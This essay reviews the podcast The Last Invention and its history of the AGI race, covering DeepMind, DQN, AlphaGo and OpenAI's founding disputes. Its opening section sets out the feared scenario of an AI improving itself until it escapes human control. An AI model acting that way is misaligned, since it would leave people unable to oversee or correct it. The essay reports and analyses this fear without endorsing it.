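# How the podcast The Last Invention tells the story of DeepMind, OpenAI and the race to build AGI

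## The podcast and its account of the race

Longview's *The Last Invention* is a documentary podcast series about the history of artificial intelligence (AI) and the current argument over where the technology leads. Audio producers Andy Mills and Matthew Boll founded Longview, and the series was the company's first release. The host is Gregory Warner, a former foreign correspondent and East Africa bureau chief for NPR, the American public radio network. Mills previously worked at The New York Times, where he helped create the audio department and its news podcast *The Daily*. In the historical episodes, Warner mostly asks the questions and Mills answers them, with interviews and old recordings in between.

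The first episode came out on 2 October 2025. The philosopher and podcaster Sam Harris played it the same day in Making Sense's *Episode 435* (2025), which described the series as a limited run of eight weekly episodes. The series ran longer than that, and episode 13 appeared on 16 April 2026. Episode 1 introduces the present-day dispute, and episodes 3 and 4, released on 9 and 16 October 2025, tell how the race to build advanced AI began. Longview followed this history with an episode on the months after ChatGPT's release. The next three episodes presented, in turn, the views of people who want to stop the race, people who want society to prepare for its outcome, and people who want it to go faster.

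The companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks. Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player who campaigns for AI safety, describes it in episode 3, *Playing the Wrong Game* (2025), as an agent that copes with the world's variety as well as people generally do. Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than any person. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety startup Conjecture, reserves the word in episode 1, *Ready or Not* (2025), for a system more competent than all of humanity put together, one that could build a whole semiconductor supply chain by itself.

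The fear is that AGI would lead quickly to superintelligence. A system that can do any mental job could do an AI researcher's job and design a better system, which could then design a better one, until people no longer controlled the result. In this account, the machine would not have to be malicious to do harm. Episode 1 compares it to someone who builds a house without thinking about the ants on the plot. AI safety is work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including by escaping human control.

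### The claim

Near the start of episode 4, *Speedrun* (2025), Warner states the thesis that some of the people most concerned about superintelligence decided, one after another, that the best protection was to "build it first and build it fast." The title of the newsletter that went out with the episode, *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence* (Warner, 2025), expresses the same idea. Longview's description of the episode names Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as examples. Musk and Altman co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Amodei worked there before founding a rival, Anthropic.

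Mills gave a fuller version in *How AI Will Save Humanity*, an interview on the technology podcast Digital Disruption. He said cynics assume that greed explains the change and that worry was bad for business. Mills finds the truth more interesting: these people came to believe that someone would build AGI, and that the best thing they could do for humanity was to get there before someone worse. He said they sincerely seem to believe that "acceleration is salvation," but added of the same story, "I'm not sure I believe it."

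This argument requires four beliefs. The first is that somebody will build AGI whatever any one person does. The second is that whoever builds it first will largely determine how things turn out, since the worried interviewees in episode 1 think humanity gets only one attempt at superintelligence. The third is that the likely winner is careless or hungry for power, and the fourth is that one's own laboratory would do better. Someone who doubts the first belief has reason to lobby for a ban instead, and someone who doubts the fourth has no reason to enter the race. Every competitor can hold the fourth belief about itself, and each new entrant gives the others another rival to beat. Mills says that Musk and Altman wanted to build AGI before Google, that Demis Hassabis of the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind wanted to build it before Musk, and that others speak of China.

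The thesis also combines the fear that the machine itself will escape control with the fear that one person or company will gain unchecked power through AGI. OpenAI's early emails call the second an "AGI dictatorship." Longview's description of the episode mentions both fears and puts a version of the second at the root of the competition. Building a rival laboratory is a fairly natural response to the fear of a monopoly, but a much less obvious one to the fear of an uncontrollable machine, because a second laboratory reduces that danger only if it gets ahead and also knows how to keep control of what it builds.

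Hassabis fits the thesis least well, at least as the podcast tells his story. An unidentified speaker in episode 4 lists him with Musk, Altman and Amodei among the worried people who started the race. But Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010, before there was a competing AGI company to fear, and in episode 3 he and his co-founder pitch investors on an age of abundance. The same speaker says that the four were the most concerned "at least nominally," which is much more suspicious than Mills's account of a sincere conversion. Episode 4 therefore contains two versions of the thesis, which differ on whether the founders' concern was sincere, the hardest point to establish.

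### Who speaks, and who does not

The interviewees in the two episodes are Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists whose work made current AI possible; Boeree and Leahy; and four writers. Karen Hao wrote *Empire of AI*, a book about OpenAI, and Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal wrote *The Optimist*, a biography of Altman. Jasmine Sun and the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose were each working on a book about AI. The episodes include no interview with Amodei or any founder of DeepMind or OpenAI, though they play archive recordings of Hassabis, Musk and Altman. The nearest thing to a view from inside OpenAI is a remark by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, which another speaker relays. It concerns strategy (who was copying whom), not motive.

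This is a reasonable way to make a history, and the writers know their subject, but it gives them only indirect evidence, of uneven quality, about why people acted. The public warnings are solid evidence of what people said. Musk's 2017 statement to a meeting of American governors that AI threatened civilization, for example, is on record. But people can have more than one reason to give a warning. Episode 4 includes the observation that OpenAI used its nonprofit mission very effectively to recruit researchers away from Google, so expressing concern was useful to the founders whether or not they meant it.

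Private emails are better evidence, because the writers did not expect the public to read them. Mills quotes from OpenAI emails that a lawsuit made public. They show that the founders raised the danger of an AGI dictatorship with one another at the time. But the founders were also bargaining over who would run the company, and they could have raised the danger to strengthen their positions.

The scene that Mills uses to begin the story of the race is among the most weakly supported. It is a 2012 meeting at which Hassabis supposedly unsettled Musk. Mills calls it a Silicon Valley folk tale and says he heard it from dozens of people. The episode also includes a version from the investor Peter Thiel, who arranged the meeting, but neither Hassabis nor Musk tells the story. The dozens of retellings may well come from one source, so their number adds little evidence.

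Hinton, Bengio, Boeree and Leahy all warn publicly about advanced AI, and none of the eight interviewees is there to argue that AGI was never a realistic prospect. The history in episodes 3 and 4 therefore takes for granted that the founders were right to think they might build AGI. Someone who thought AGI was a sales pitch would interpret the same events quite differently. Mills told Digital Disruption that skeptics were not shaping the conversation closest to the technology, and that the series would come back to them. It did so on 20 February 2026, in an episode with the critics Ed Zitron, Gary Marcus and Arvind Narayanan.

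Mills has said that most of his personal circle were what the series calls doomers, people who want to halt the race. He leaned that way himself in the spring of 2025, but later found the case for acceleration compelling too. He says he wanted to make an "AI 101" that puts each camp's argument at its best, and that the risk of extinction interests him more than the economics. Warner at first thought his old friend had become irrational. His stated aim was to take the fears seriously without accepting them uncritically. In his spoken introduction, Making Sense's *The Last Invention* (2025), Harris praised the makers for representing both sides, which he says he does not manage to do himself. Harris is also an interviewee in the series and a committed party to the dispute, so his praise is more a friend's recommendation than a review.

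### From Deep Blue to ImageNet

Episode 3 uses games to explain how the founders came to think AGI was possible. In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its special chips could examine up to 200 million positions a second. In 2011 another IBM system, Watson, beat two of the best players of the television quiz Jeopardy! Newspapers and IBM expected great things to follow, but little did. Mills says this was because engineers had put the knowledge in by hand, using chess rules and positions for Deep Blue and encyclopedias for Watson, so each machine was superb at its own game and useless outside it. Bengio says in the episode that Deep Blue's way of winning was nothing like how people play chess.

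A neural network is a program made of many simple, connected units that learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. Hinton had worked on neural networks since 1972, and for most of that time his colleagues thought they were a dead end. One professor told a prospective student that working with Hinton would end the student's career. Bengio's students were afraid that studying the subject would make it harder to get jobs.

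The critics also had a technical objection. A network learns by adjusting the strength of its connections a little at a time to improve its results, and Hinton compares the danger to that of a hiker who only walks uphill and so gets stuck on top of a small hill, far from the real mountain. Mills tells listeners that an algorithm called backpropagation solved this by letting the network retrace its steps, but that is not really what it does. Backpropagation works backward from an error to calculate how much each connection contributed to it, so that the program can adjust all of them to make the error smaller. It finds the uphill direction at every step with little computation, but it does not get the hiker off a small hill. Instead, large networks turned out to get stuck less badly than the critics had expected.

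The networks still lacked data and computing power. The internet supplied the data, and the video game industry supplied the computing power with graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed to draw fast-moving images. In 2012 Hinton and two graduate students at the University of Toronto used both to enter ImageNet, a contest in which programs label photographs. One of the students was Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI. The best earlier systems had mislabeled one picture in every four or five, and the Toronto network cut the error rate nearly in half. Mills calls the earlier entrants expert systems, which slightly overstates the contrast. Many of them also learned from examples, but they used visual features that engineers had designed by hand, while the Toronto network learned its features from the data.

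According to Hinton, some of the strongest opponents of neural networks changed their minds almost at once. Google hired him and his students and used the method in its products, including image search. Nobody can tell by looking at a trained network why it gives a particular answer, but researchers accepted this in exchange for better performance. Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI safety, now tries to explain how the networks reach their answers.

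Nobody had written rules for cats or teacups into the program that labeled photographs. Although it was a long way from AGI, this suggested that the same approach might work on other kinds of data. One researcher recalled thinking that if it worked for images, there was no limit. In Mills's telling, Google saw a way to improve its products, while Hassabis and his colleagues at DeepMind saw their path to AGI. Their Atari-playing program came next, and later AlphaGo. Their pursuit of AGI was unusual. Roose says in episode 1 that even a decade ago, people at the biggest technology companies got laughed at for talking about AGI, as if they were planning a hotel chain on Mars.

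### The Extropians

Episode 6, *The AI Doomers* (2025), goes back to the Extropians, a group of libertarian futurists that formed in the 1980s around Max More and the designer Natasha Vita-More. They took their name from "extropy," meant as the opposite of entropy, the tendency toward disorder. On an early internet mailing list they discussed colonies on Mars, radical life extension, nanotechnology and freezing heads for later revival. Max More signed up for the freezing in 1986 and still wears the tag. The group's main topic was superintelligence, which most of them hoped to merge with rather than fight.

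Several people on the list matter to the later story. Shane Legg went on to found DeepMind with Hassabis. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the danger to a wide public. Altman read it before he helped start OpenAI. Marvin Minsky, who had been at the 1956 summer meeting that gave AI its name, also took part. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who joined at about fifteen or sixteen, wrote the most. He posted in the middle of the night so that his parents wouldn't know.

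Yudkowsky at first wanted superintelligence to arrive as soon as possible. In the early 2000s he was running the Singularity Institute and telling audiences, eventually including one at Google, that no human project mattered more than building AI. Then he concluded that nobody would be able to control the result, a change of mind opposite to that of the founders in episode 4. He now campaigns to stop the work, and the title of the book he wrote with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a fair summary of his position.

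Leahy overstates the Extropians' influence when he says in episode 6 that everything in today's argument, from ChatGPT to the fear of extinction, descends from them. The episode does show that important people knew one another and shared a vocabulary early, but Hinton came to his fears another way. He spent decades on neural networks to understand the brain, and until fairly recently he thought the danger was a long way off. Bengio was also working on neural networks in universities, and OpenAI and DeepMind used those networks. The Extropians contributed the belief that superintelligence was coming and would decide the human future, along with some of the people who acted on that belief.

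Thiel helped to fund Yudkowsky's institute. When Legg and Hassabis looked for backers in Silicon Valley in 2010, they found that almost nobody there took AGI seriously. Thiel became their first big investor, reportedly with about $2.5 million. Mills describes the investment as a bet on ambitious technology when most of the money was going to dating apps. He does not think Thiel was convinced that Legg and Hassabis would succeed.

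## DeepMind from its founding to AlphaGo, 2010 to 2016

Demis Hassabis was 34 when he and Legg were looking for that funding. In episode 3 of *The Last Invention*, Mills explains the founding of DeepMind through Hassabis's childhood. He was playing chess against adults at four. By 13 he had reached master standard and was the second-highest-rated under-14 player in the world, according to Giacaglia's *DeepMind*. He also won the Pentamind, a world championship in which each entrant plays several board and card games. In Mills's account, Hassabis wondered why he was good at so many games and whether he could build the same general ability into a machine.

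The episode then covers Hassabis's time at Cambridge, his games studio and his doctorate in neuroscience, and makes some slips. Mills leaves out Theme Park, the best-selling computer game that, according to LCFI's *Demis Hassabis*, he designed and programmed at 17. Hassabis ran his studio, Elixir, from 1998 to 2005 and closed it at 28, not in his early twenties as the episode says. Mills also says that the journal *Science* put his thesis paper among the ten breakthroughs of 2007, but the journal listed his research on memory and imagination, which he did before he finished the thesis. He and his colleagues found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for forming memories, also had trouble imagining new scenes.

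Shane Legg was a postdoctoral researcher at University College London, though Mills describes him as a fellow student. He had already written a thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008).

More seriously, episode 3 never mentions the third co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman. He was a friend of the Hassabis family who had helped set up a telephone helpline for young Muslims and worked on policy for the Mayor of London. He had no background in AI research. When he joined the investment firm Greylock, its partner Reid Hoffman introduced him as a DeepMind co-founder in the firm's *Welcome, Mustafa Suleyman*. Without him, the episode presents DeepMind's founders as two scientists pursuing an idea and leaves out the one who pushed hardest for outside control of the technology.

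### The investors and the sale

The founders met Thiel through Yudkowsky's circle, at a party at Thiel's house in 2010. Hassabis had decided to talk about chess, and told Thiel that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, two pieces nominally worth the same. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), which is based on a New York Times report, puts Thiel's investment at about $2.25 million. The podcast gives a similar figure of about $2.5 million.

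Thiel's side came to own more of DeepMind than that first sum suggests. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* used the British company register to show that his Founders Fund held 4,490,487 of the 16,406,358 shares, or 27 percent, when Google bought the company. Hassabis held 21 percent. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who worried about AI and gave money to safety work, had far less. In a comment that appears to be his, under the post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he explains that his fund missed the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1 percent. So a worried investor did help fund DeepMind, but he didn't get it started and his stake gave him little power over it.

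Google confirmed the purchase on 26 January 2014. Reported prices ranged from $400 million to $650 million. The higher figure looks right, because *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* (Knowles, 2026) gives Hassabis's share of the proceeds as $136 million, and 21 percent of $650 million is almost exactly that. At that price, Founders Fund's shares would have been worth about $178 million.

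### How much safety had to do with it

Episode 4 includes Hassabis among the worried founders, but nothing in episode 3 prepares the listener for this. Legg, another DeepMind founder, fits that description better, though the podcast barely mentions his fears.

In a written interview on the forum LessWrong in June 2011, about a year after DeepMind's founding, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, he said the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI might be 5 percent or it might be 50, and that nobody had a good estimate. He was already working to build the technology when he expressed these fears, four years before OpenAI was founded.

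His answers in the interview also suggest why. When asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI safe before building it, Legg saw a chicken-and-egg problem. Nobody agreed on how a human-level system would work, so an abstract analysis of its dangers would be shaky. This is an argument for learning about safety by building AI. Legg's case therefore supports half of the podcast's thesis, that fear of AI and work on building it went together at DeepMind from the beginning. The other half, the fear that someone worse would build it first, isn't needed to explain this.

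The evidence about Hassabis himself is weaker for the early years than for the sale to Google. DeepMind's founders asked Google for an ethics board and a promise that the military would not use their technology. In 2019, Hal Hodson reported in *1843*, The Economist's magazine, that the two companies had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" giving the board control of any AGI that DeepMind made. Founders who wanted only the best price had no reason to bargain for this, but safety was not the only other reason to do so, since the agreement also protected their laboratory from Google.

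The board reportedly met once, in 2015, and Google never published a list of its members. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure that would give them more independence, until Google ended the talks in 2021, as Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build weapons. These events show that the founders' terms did little to constrain Google once it owned the company, though they don't prove that the founders were insincere in 2014.

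Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), discusses safety more than the podcast does. The Wire's review, *No, the People Who Are Building AI Don't Know*, praises Mallaby for returning to the subject throughout and describes the failed attempts at governance that the book records, including an independent panel that reviewed DeepMind's health care work. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of the biography, Suleyman was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for the ethics and safety board.

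Knowles reads the book as centering instead on Hassabis's hope that DeepMind would be the first company to create AGI. Hinton once called Hassabis the most competitive person he had ever met, according to *Book Review* in the newsletter Millicosm, which takes the remark from Mallaby. A wish to be first and a fear of what a careless winner might do lead to the same behavior, so it is hard to separate the two motives by looking at his actions. Hassabis expressed the fear at a June 2026 event transcribed by Stanford GSB (2026), where he warned of a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and called for regulation quick enough to keep up, but those remarks are weak evidence about his motives in 2010.

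### How a program learned Atari

DeepMind's first famous result was a program that learned to play Atari games through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to raise a score. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues described the program in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) and an improved version in *Nature* in February 2015.

The researchers shrank each frame to a grayscale image of 84 by 84 pixels. They gave a neural network four recent frames together because one still image can't show which way a bullet is moving. For each possible joystick action, the network estimated how many more points the program could expect if it took that action and then played well. Researchers call this estimate Q, which is why the program was called the deep Q-network, or DQN.

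At first the estimates were worthless and the program moved at random. After each action it stored what had been on the screen, what it had done, what it had scored and what appeared next. Training then adjusted the network's connections so that its estimate for the action moved closer to a target:

target = r + γ × (highest Q on the next screen)

Here r is the reward just received, and γ (gamma) is a discount, set at 0.99, that makes later points count for slightly less, so a point fifty decisions away counts for about 0.6. Suppose a shot destroys an alien. The network first learns that the moment just before the hit is valuable. It then learns to value the moment before that, because it leads there, and over many games it learns to value earlier moments, back to the decision to fire. As the estimates improved, the program chose the action with the highest estimate more often, but it still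 made some random moves to keep exploring.

Storing past experience also mattered. Neighboring frames are nearly identical, and a network that learns from them in order tends to adjust too much to whatever has just happened, so the researchers trained it on random samples from up to a million stored moments. In the *Nature* paper, they compared this to the way the hippocampus, which Hassabis had studied earlier, may replay recent experience.

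Mills tells listeners that DeepMind gave the system no instructions, data or information. Nobody gave it the rules or a strategy, but it did have the score, a list of the available actions and, in the 2015 version, a signal during training when it lost a life. The learning method was general, but the researchers trained a fresh network for every game, and a network that had mastered one game couldn't play the next.

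The podcast's claims about Space Invaders are much too strong. In a recording that Mills plays, Hassabis says that after a night's training the program played better than any human could, and Mills adds that it earned a perfect score. The published averages are more modest:

| Space Invaders, average score | Random play | DQN | Human player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mnih and colleagues, 2013 | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |
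| Mnih and colleagues, 2015 | 148 | 1,976 | 1,652 |

The 2013 paper came out about five weeks before Google confirmed the purchase. The program it described beat the human player at Breakout, Enduro and Pong, three of the seven games, but was far behind at Space Invaders. The 2015 version passed the human score at Space Invaders, but that score came from a professional games tester with about two hours' practice at each game, and dedicated players have scored far more. The two human scores in the table also differ by more than a factor of two, so "human level" depended a good deal on which player DeepMind used for comparison.

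Hassabis also says in the recording that the program had learned that the mothership was worth the most points. The published programs could not have learned this, because the researchers turned every gain in score into a reward of 1, whether the program hit the mothership or an ordinary alien. They did this so that the same training settings would work for every game. The program in the demonstration may have been different. DQN also lacked the "accurate model of this world" that Hassabis describes, at least in the usual sense of a model that predicts what will happen next. It learned which actions earned rewards, such as firing ahead of a moving target.

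The achievement was still large. By 2015 the same method had reached at least three-quarters of the tester's score in 29 of 49 games. It failed in games where rewards were rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring anything, DQN averaged zero.

### AlphaGo

Go was a harder problem. A player has about 250 legal moves at a typical turn, against about 35 in chess, and it is difficult to tell who is ahead mid-game. David Silver and colleagues explained DeepMind's program in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016).

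DeepMind first trained a policy network, which estimates which moves are worth considering, on 30 million positions from games played online by strong amateurs and professionals. The network learned to predict the human's next move 57 percent of the time. It then improved through self-play, which means playing against versions of itself. Training strengthened the choices that led to wins and weakened the ones that led to losses. DeepMind chose the opponents at random from earlier versions of the network, rather than using an identical copy as Mills says, so that it wouldn't learn tricks that worked only against its latest version. The improved network beat the original in more than 80 percent of their games.

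DeepMind also used self-play to train a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. It trained the network on 30 million positions, each from a different game, because positions from the same game are so alike that the network would otherwise have memorized results.

During a match, AlphaGo combined these networks with a search. It followed a promising line of moves from the current position until it reached a new position. It evaluated that position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a fast, crude playout to the end of the game, then used this average to update its estimate of every move along the line. Then it tried another line, favoring moves that the policy network rated highly or that had done well so far, while giving some preference to moves it had hardly explored. After many thousands of these trials, it played the move it had explored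 most.

Episode 4 barely mentions AlphaGo's search, so it overstates the contrast with Deep Blue. Both programs looked ahead through possible moves, but AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions because it used neural networks to choose which moves to explore and to evaluate positions.

Mills connects self-play with the fear that an AGI could improve itself until it far surpassed people. The comparison became more striking in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. But Go suits self-play unusually well, because the rules determine the winner automatically and immediately, and the program can play as many games as its computers allow. A system trying to improve at running a company would get slower and much less reliable feedback.

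### The match in Seoul

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. It played Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, in March 2016. According to Mills, nearly everyone expected Lee to win, and even Google thought its system would probably lose. As evidence he cites Hassabis's later remark that the team "was given just a 5% chance," which sounds like an estimate from outside Google.

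The result was a surprise, but expert opinion beforehand was more divided than the 5 percent figure suggests. *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* records that the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer expected Lee to win, while Hajin Lee, the secretary-general of the International Go Federation, thought the chances were equal. Lee Sedol himself predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1.

AlphaGo won the match 4–1. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Professionals usually avoid this because it gives the opponent too much secure territory along the side. The commentators suspected a mistake, but the stone later proved useful across the middle of the board, and Lee resigned the game.

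Mills says that after move 37, DeepMind's researchers dug through the system, wrote a paper about it and still couldn't get a satisfying explanation. If he means the *Nature* paper, he has the order of events wrong. KubeDojo's *AlphaGo* dates that paper to 28 January and the start of the match to 9 March, so the paper could not have been an attempt to explain the move.

DeepMind could explain part of the move. Silver told *Wired* after the game that the policy network had put the chance of a human playing there at about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo's search examined the move anyway and found that it led to good positions. *What was so great about Move 37* would accept this kind of explanation if the search were small enough, but mainly seeks an intuition that a person could use to find the move without brute force. The search doesn't supply that intuition, and it relies on the value network's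 evaluations of positions, which are as opaque as any other neural network's. Mills is right that AlphaGo remains partly a black box, but more of the move can be explained than he suggests.

He also leaves out the fourth game, which Lee won. Lee played a move that AlphaGo had also given odds of about one in ten thousand, and the program misjudged the position and its play collapsed. This is awkward for a story about machine creativity, because the system that had found a brilliant move in one game failed to anticipate one three days later.

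People did not catch up with Go programs after Lee's win. In 2026 Shin Jinseo, one of Lee's successors, beat the program KataGo two games to one, but he started each game with a two-stone handicap in his favor, roughly the value of an extra move. Lantz's *Go Lives* treats the result as a dramatic success.

Bengio says in episode 4 that AlphaGo made him feel AI was getting close to something important. The match also alarmed Musk, who by then was funding a rival. The Wire's review retells a scene from Mallaby's book in which Hassabis, celebrating the victory on a Seoul street at midnight, says that DeepMind can now solve protein folding, the problem of predicting the shape a protein takes. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the resulting program, AlphaFold.

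## Musk, Altman and the founding of OpenAI, 2012 to 2018

During the Seoul match, Musk was funding OpenAI, a three-month-old rival to DeepMind. Episode 4 of The Last Invention traces OpenAI to the 2012 meeting that Thiel arranged between Musk and Hassabis. In Thiel's account, which he gave to the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, Hassabis said he was working on the most important project in the world, a superhuman AI. Musk said the same of his own project, settling people on other planets in case of a disaster on Earth. Hassabis answered that his AI would be able to follow them to Mars, and Musk went quiet.

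Hao says in the episode that Musk then invested in DeepMind to keep watch on Hassabis. The evidence for this is better than for the conversation, because Musk told CNBC in June 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on AI, not to make a return. When Google moved to buy DeepMind, Musk tried to buy it himself and failed. Mills doesn't give the size of Musk's stake or the terms of his bid.

After the sale, Musk began to warn the public. In August 2014 he wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Hagey says Musk also met President Obama, who understood the risks but cared about the economic benefits too. Musk came away thinking Obama would do nothing about the threat to human survival. He then held dinners where technology leaders, including Altman, discussed how to stop Google from building a dangerous AI.

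Musk himself names a different opponent, Google's co-founder Larry Page, who plays no part in the episode. He told Tucker Carlson that OpenAI exists because Page, then a close friend, did not take AI safety seriously enough. Readers commenting on *OpenAI email archives*, a collection of the founders' correspondence on LessWrong, quote that interview and a New York Times account of a party at which Page looked forward to many kinds of intelligence competing for resources. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist," and Musk later described the insult as the last straw. But according to Fortune (2023), he has also said that the friendship ended over OpenAI, and that the key moment was hiring Sutskever away from Google. The two accounts are somewhat hard to reconcile, and Musk gave both after he had begun competing with Google and OpenAI.

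### Altman's proposal

In 2015 Altman was president of Y Combinator, a startup investor that had helped Airbnb, DoorDash and Instacart grow. Hagey calls him a once-in-a-generation talent at raising money. She says that he persuades people he can see the future, and that he has enough relationships and favors to call on to make almost anything happen in Silicon Valley.

Altman first emailed Musk about a laboratory on 25 May 2015. He wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not." In that case, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI," with a nonprofit to hold the technology for the world. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation, which is less enthusiastic than the "great, let's do that" in the podcast.

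This document supports the podcast's thesis more directly than any other. Altman wrote in private, before there was a company to promote, that AGI was coming anyway and that the choice was about who built it. But he was writing to Musk, a rich man who he knew was afraid of Google, and he gave no reason for thinking that Google would build AGI badly.

A month later he sent a fuller plan. The laboratory would treat safety as a "first-class requirement" and use the first general AI to empower individuals, since a future with widely distributed power seemed safest. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Although the project was meant to keep AGI out of the hands of a few, five people would decide what that good was when it wasn't obvious: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk agreed to all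 of it.

In the episode, Musk objects in 2017 that he had given his money to a nonprofit. That was true, but he had doubts about the nonprofit form from the start. On 20 November 2015 he told Altman that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. He also thought that announcing the planned $100 million would sound hopeless next to Google's spending, so he told the others to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever nobody else gave. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports that, by OpenAI's later count, Musk gave under $45 million and everyone else combined gave over $90 million. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts Musk's contribution at $38 million.

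The founders' commitment to openness was weaker than the podcast's phrase "open source" suggests. In January 2016, three weeks after the launch, a correspondent warned Musk that giving the research away could make the world less safe. Sutskever argued to his colleagues that if an AI can improve itself very suddenly, and a safe one is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough computers to build the unsafe one first. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI, and that "open" meant sharing the benefits, not necessarily the science. He added that sharing everything was still right for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered, "Yup." The founders saw openness as a remedy for monopoly, but they knew within a month of the launch that it might increase the danger of an uncontrollable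 machine.

### The first staff

Few people in technology expected AGI soon at the time, so in Hao's account the laboratory attracted those who did. Some feared that AGI would end humanity and wanted to prevent it, while others expected a utopia. The two groups got along because they had more in common with each other than with the rest of the field, which thought the idea was silly. Sutskever came from Google and Greg Brockman from the payments company Stripe, and Amodei joined later.

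Mills says that these people left big paychecks because they believed in the mission. The emails support this for some of them. In February 2016 Brockman wrote that members of the founding team earned $275,000 a year plus some Y Combinator stock. One of them had received a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory, and a candidate close to accepting OpenAI's offer was earning $800,000 at that laboratory. OpenAI's salaries had started at $175,000. On launch day Altman proposed raising them, after hearing that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers."

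The researchers' sacrifices are fairly good evidence that they were sincere. The public mission statement is much weaker evidence of the founders' sincerity, because Musk wrote while he and Altman were drafting it that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent."

### The fight for control

By 2017 OpenAI's problem was the cost of computing. Sutskever told Musk in June that a large cluster of machines had once given a laboratory only a modest advantage, the ability to run many experiments at the same time, so a university could still compete. Engineers had now learned to join hundreds of GPUs together for a single experiment, which could be a hundred times bigger without being much slower. As a result, the smallest cluster that could compete was 10 to 100 times as large as before. In July he asked to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost about $12 million, plus $5 to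 $6 million to run for a year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, though he thought that less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough for AGI.

Donations were unlikely to cover that, and investors want a return. In the podcast, Altman's side takes the idea of a for-profit arm to Musk. But according to Brockman's notes of a meeting on 13 July, Musk said that a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any longer, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and said it was perhaps another reason to change course. On 11 August an OpenAI program beat top professionals at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk told the others that this was "the triggering event" for the next step.

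Episode 4 also presents Musk as imposing game-playing on a team that had other ideas. In the emails, Musk does press for a quick, visible success. But Sutskever's June report described self-play as "magical" and a key path to AGI, and Brockman still called it a credible path in January 2018.

The negotiations lasted about six weeks. Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own 50 to 60 percent of the company. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control," but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members, and that he would accept no less than a quarter of the influence. OpenAI (2024), a post written to rebut his lawsuit, describes this as a demand for absolute control and includes his promise to dilute that control only in the email it reproduces. The post also says that Musk told the others on a call that he didn't care about equity for himself but needed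 $80 billion for a city on Mars. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a company for the venture, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

Five days later Sutskever sent the email that Mills quotes. Mills credits it to him alone, but ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* notes that Brockman also signed it. The two told Musk that although he had said he did not want to control AGI, he had shown in the negotiations that absolute control was extremely important to him. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship." They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, so they thought it made no sense to build a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose.

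The podcast leaves out the rest of the email, in which they put similar questions to Altman. They could not understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, since his stated reasons kept changing. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and wanted to know how it connected to his political goals. They also criticized themselves for ignoring the question of control because they were thinking about what their shares would be worth in two or three years.

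Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and that this was "the final straw." Mills leaves out the rest of the reply, in which Musk told them either to leave and do something on their own or to continue OpenAI as a nonprofit. Musk said he would give no more money until they committed to stay, because otherwise he was a fool providing free funding for their startup.

### Musk's departure

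In the podcast, Musk storms out because OpenAI is becoming a for-profit he cannot control. In fact, the others gave up the for-profit plan that same week, and he stayed for another five months.

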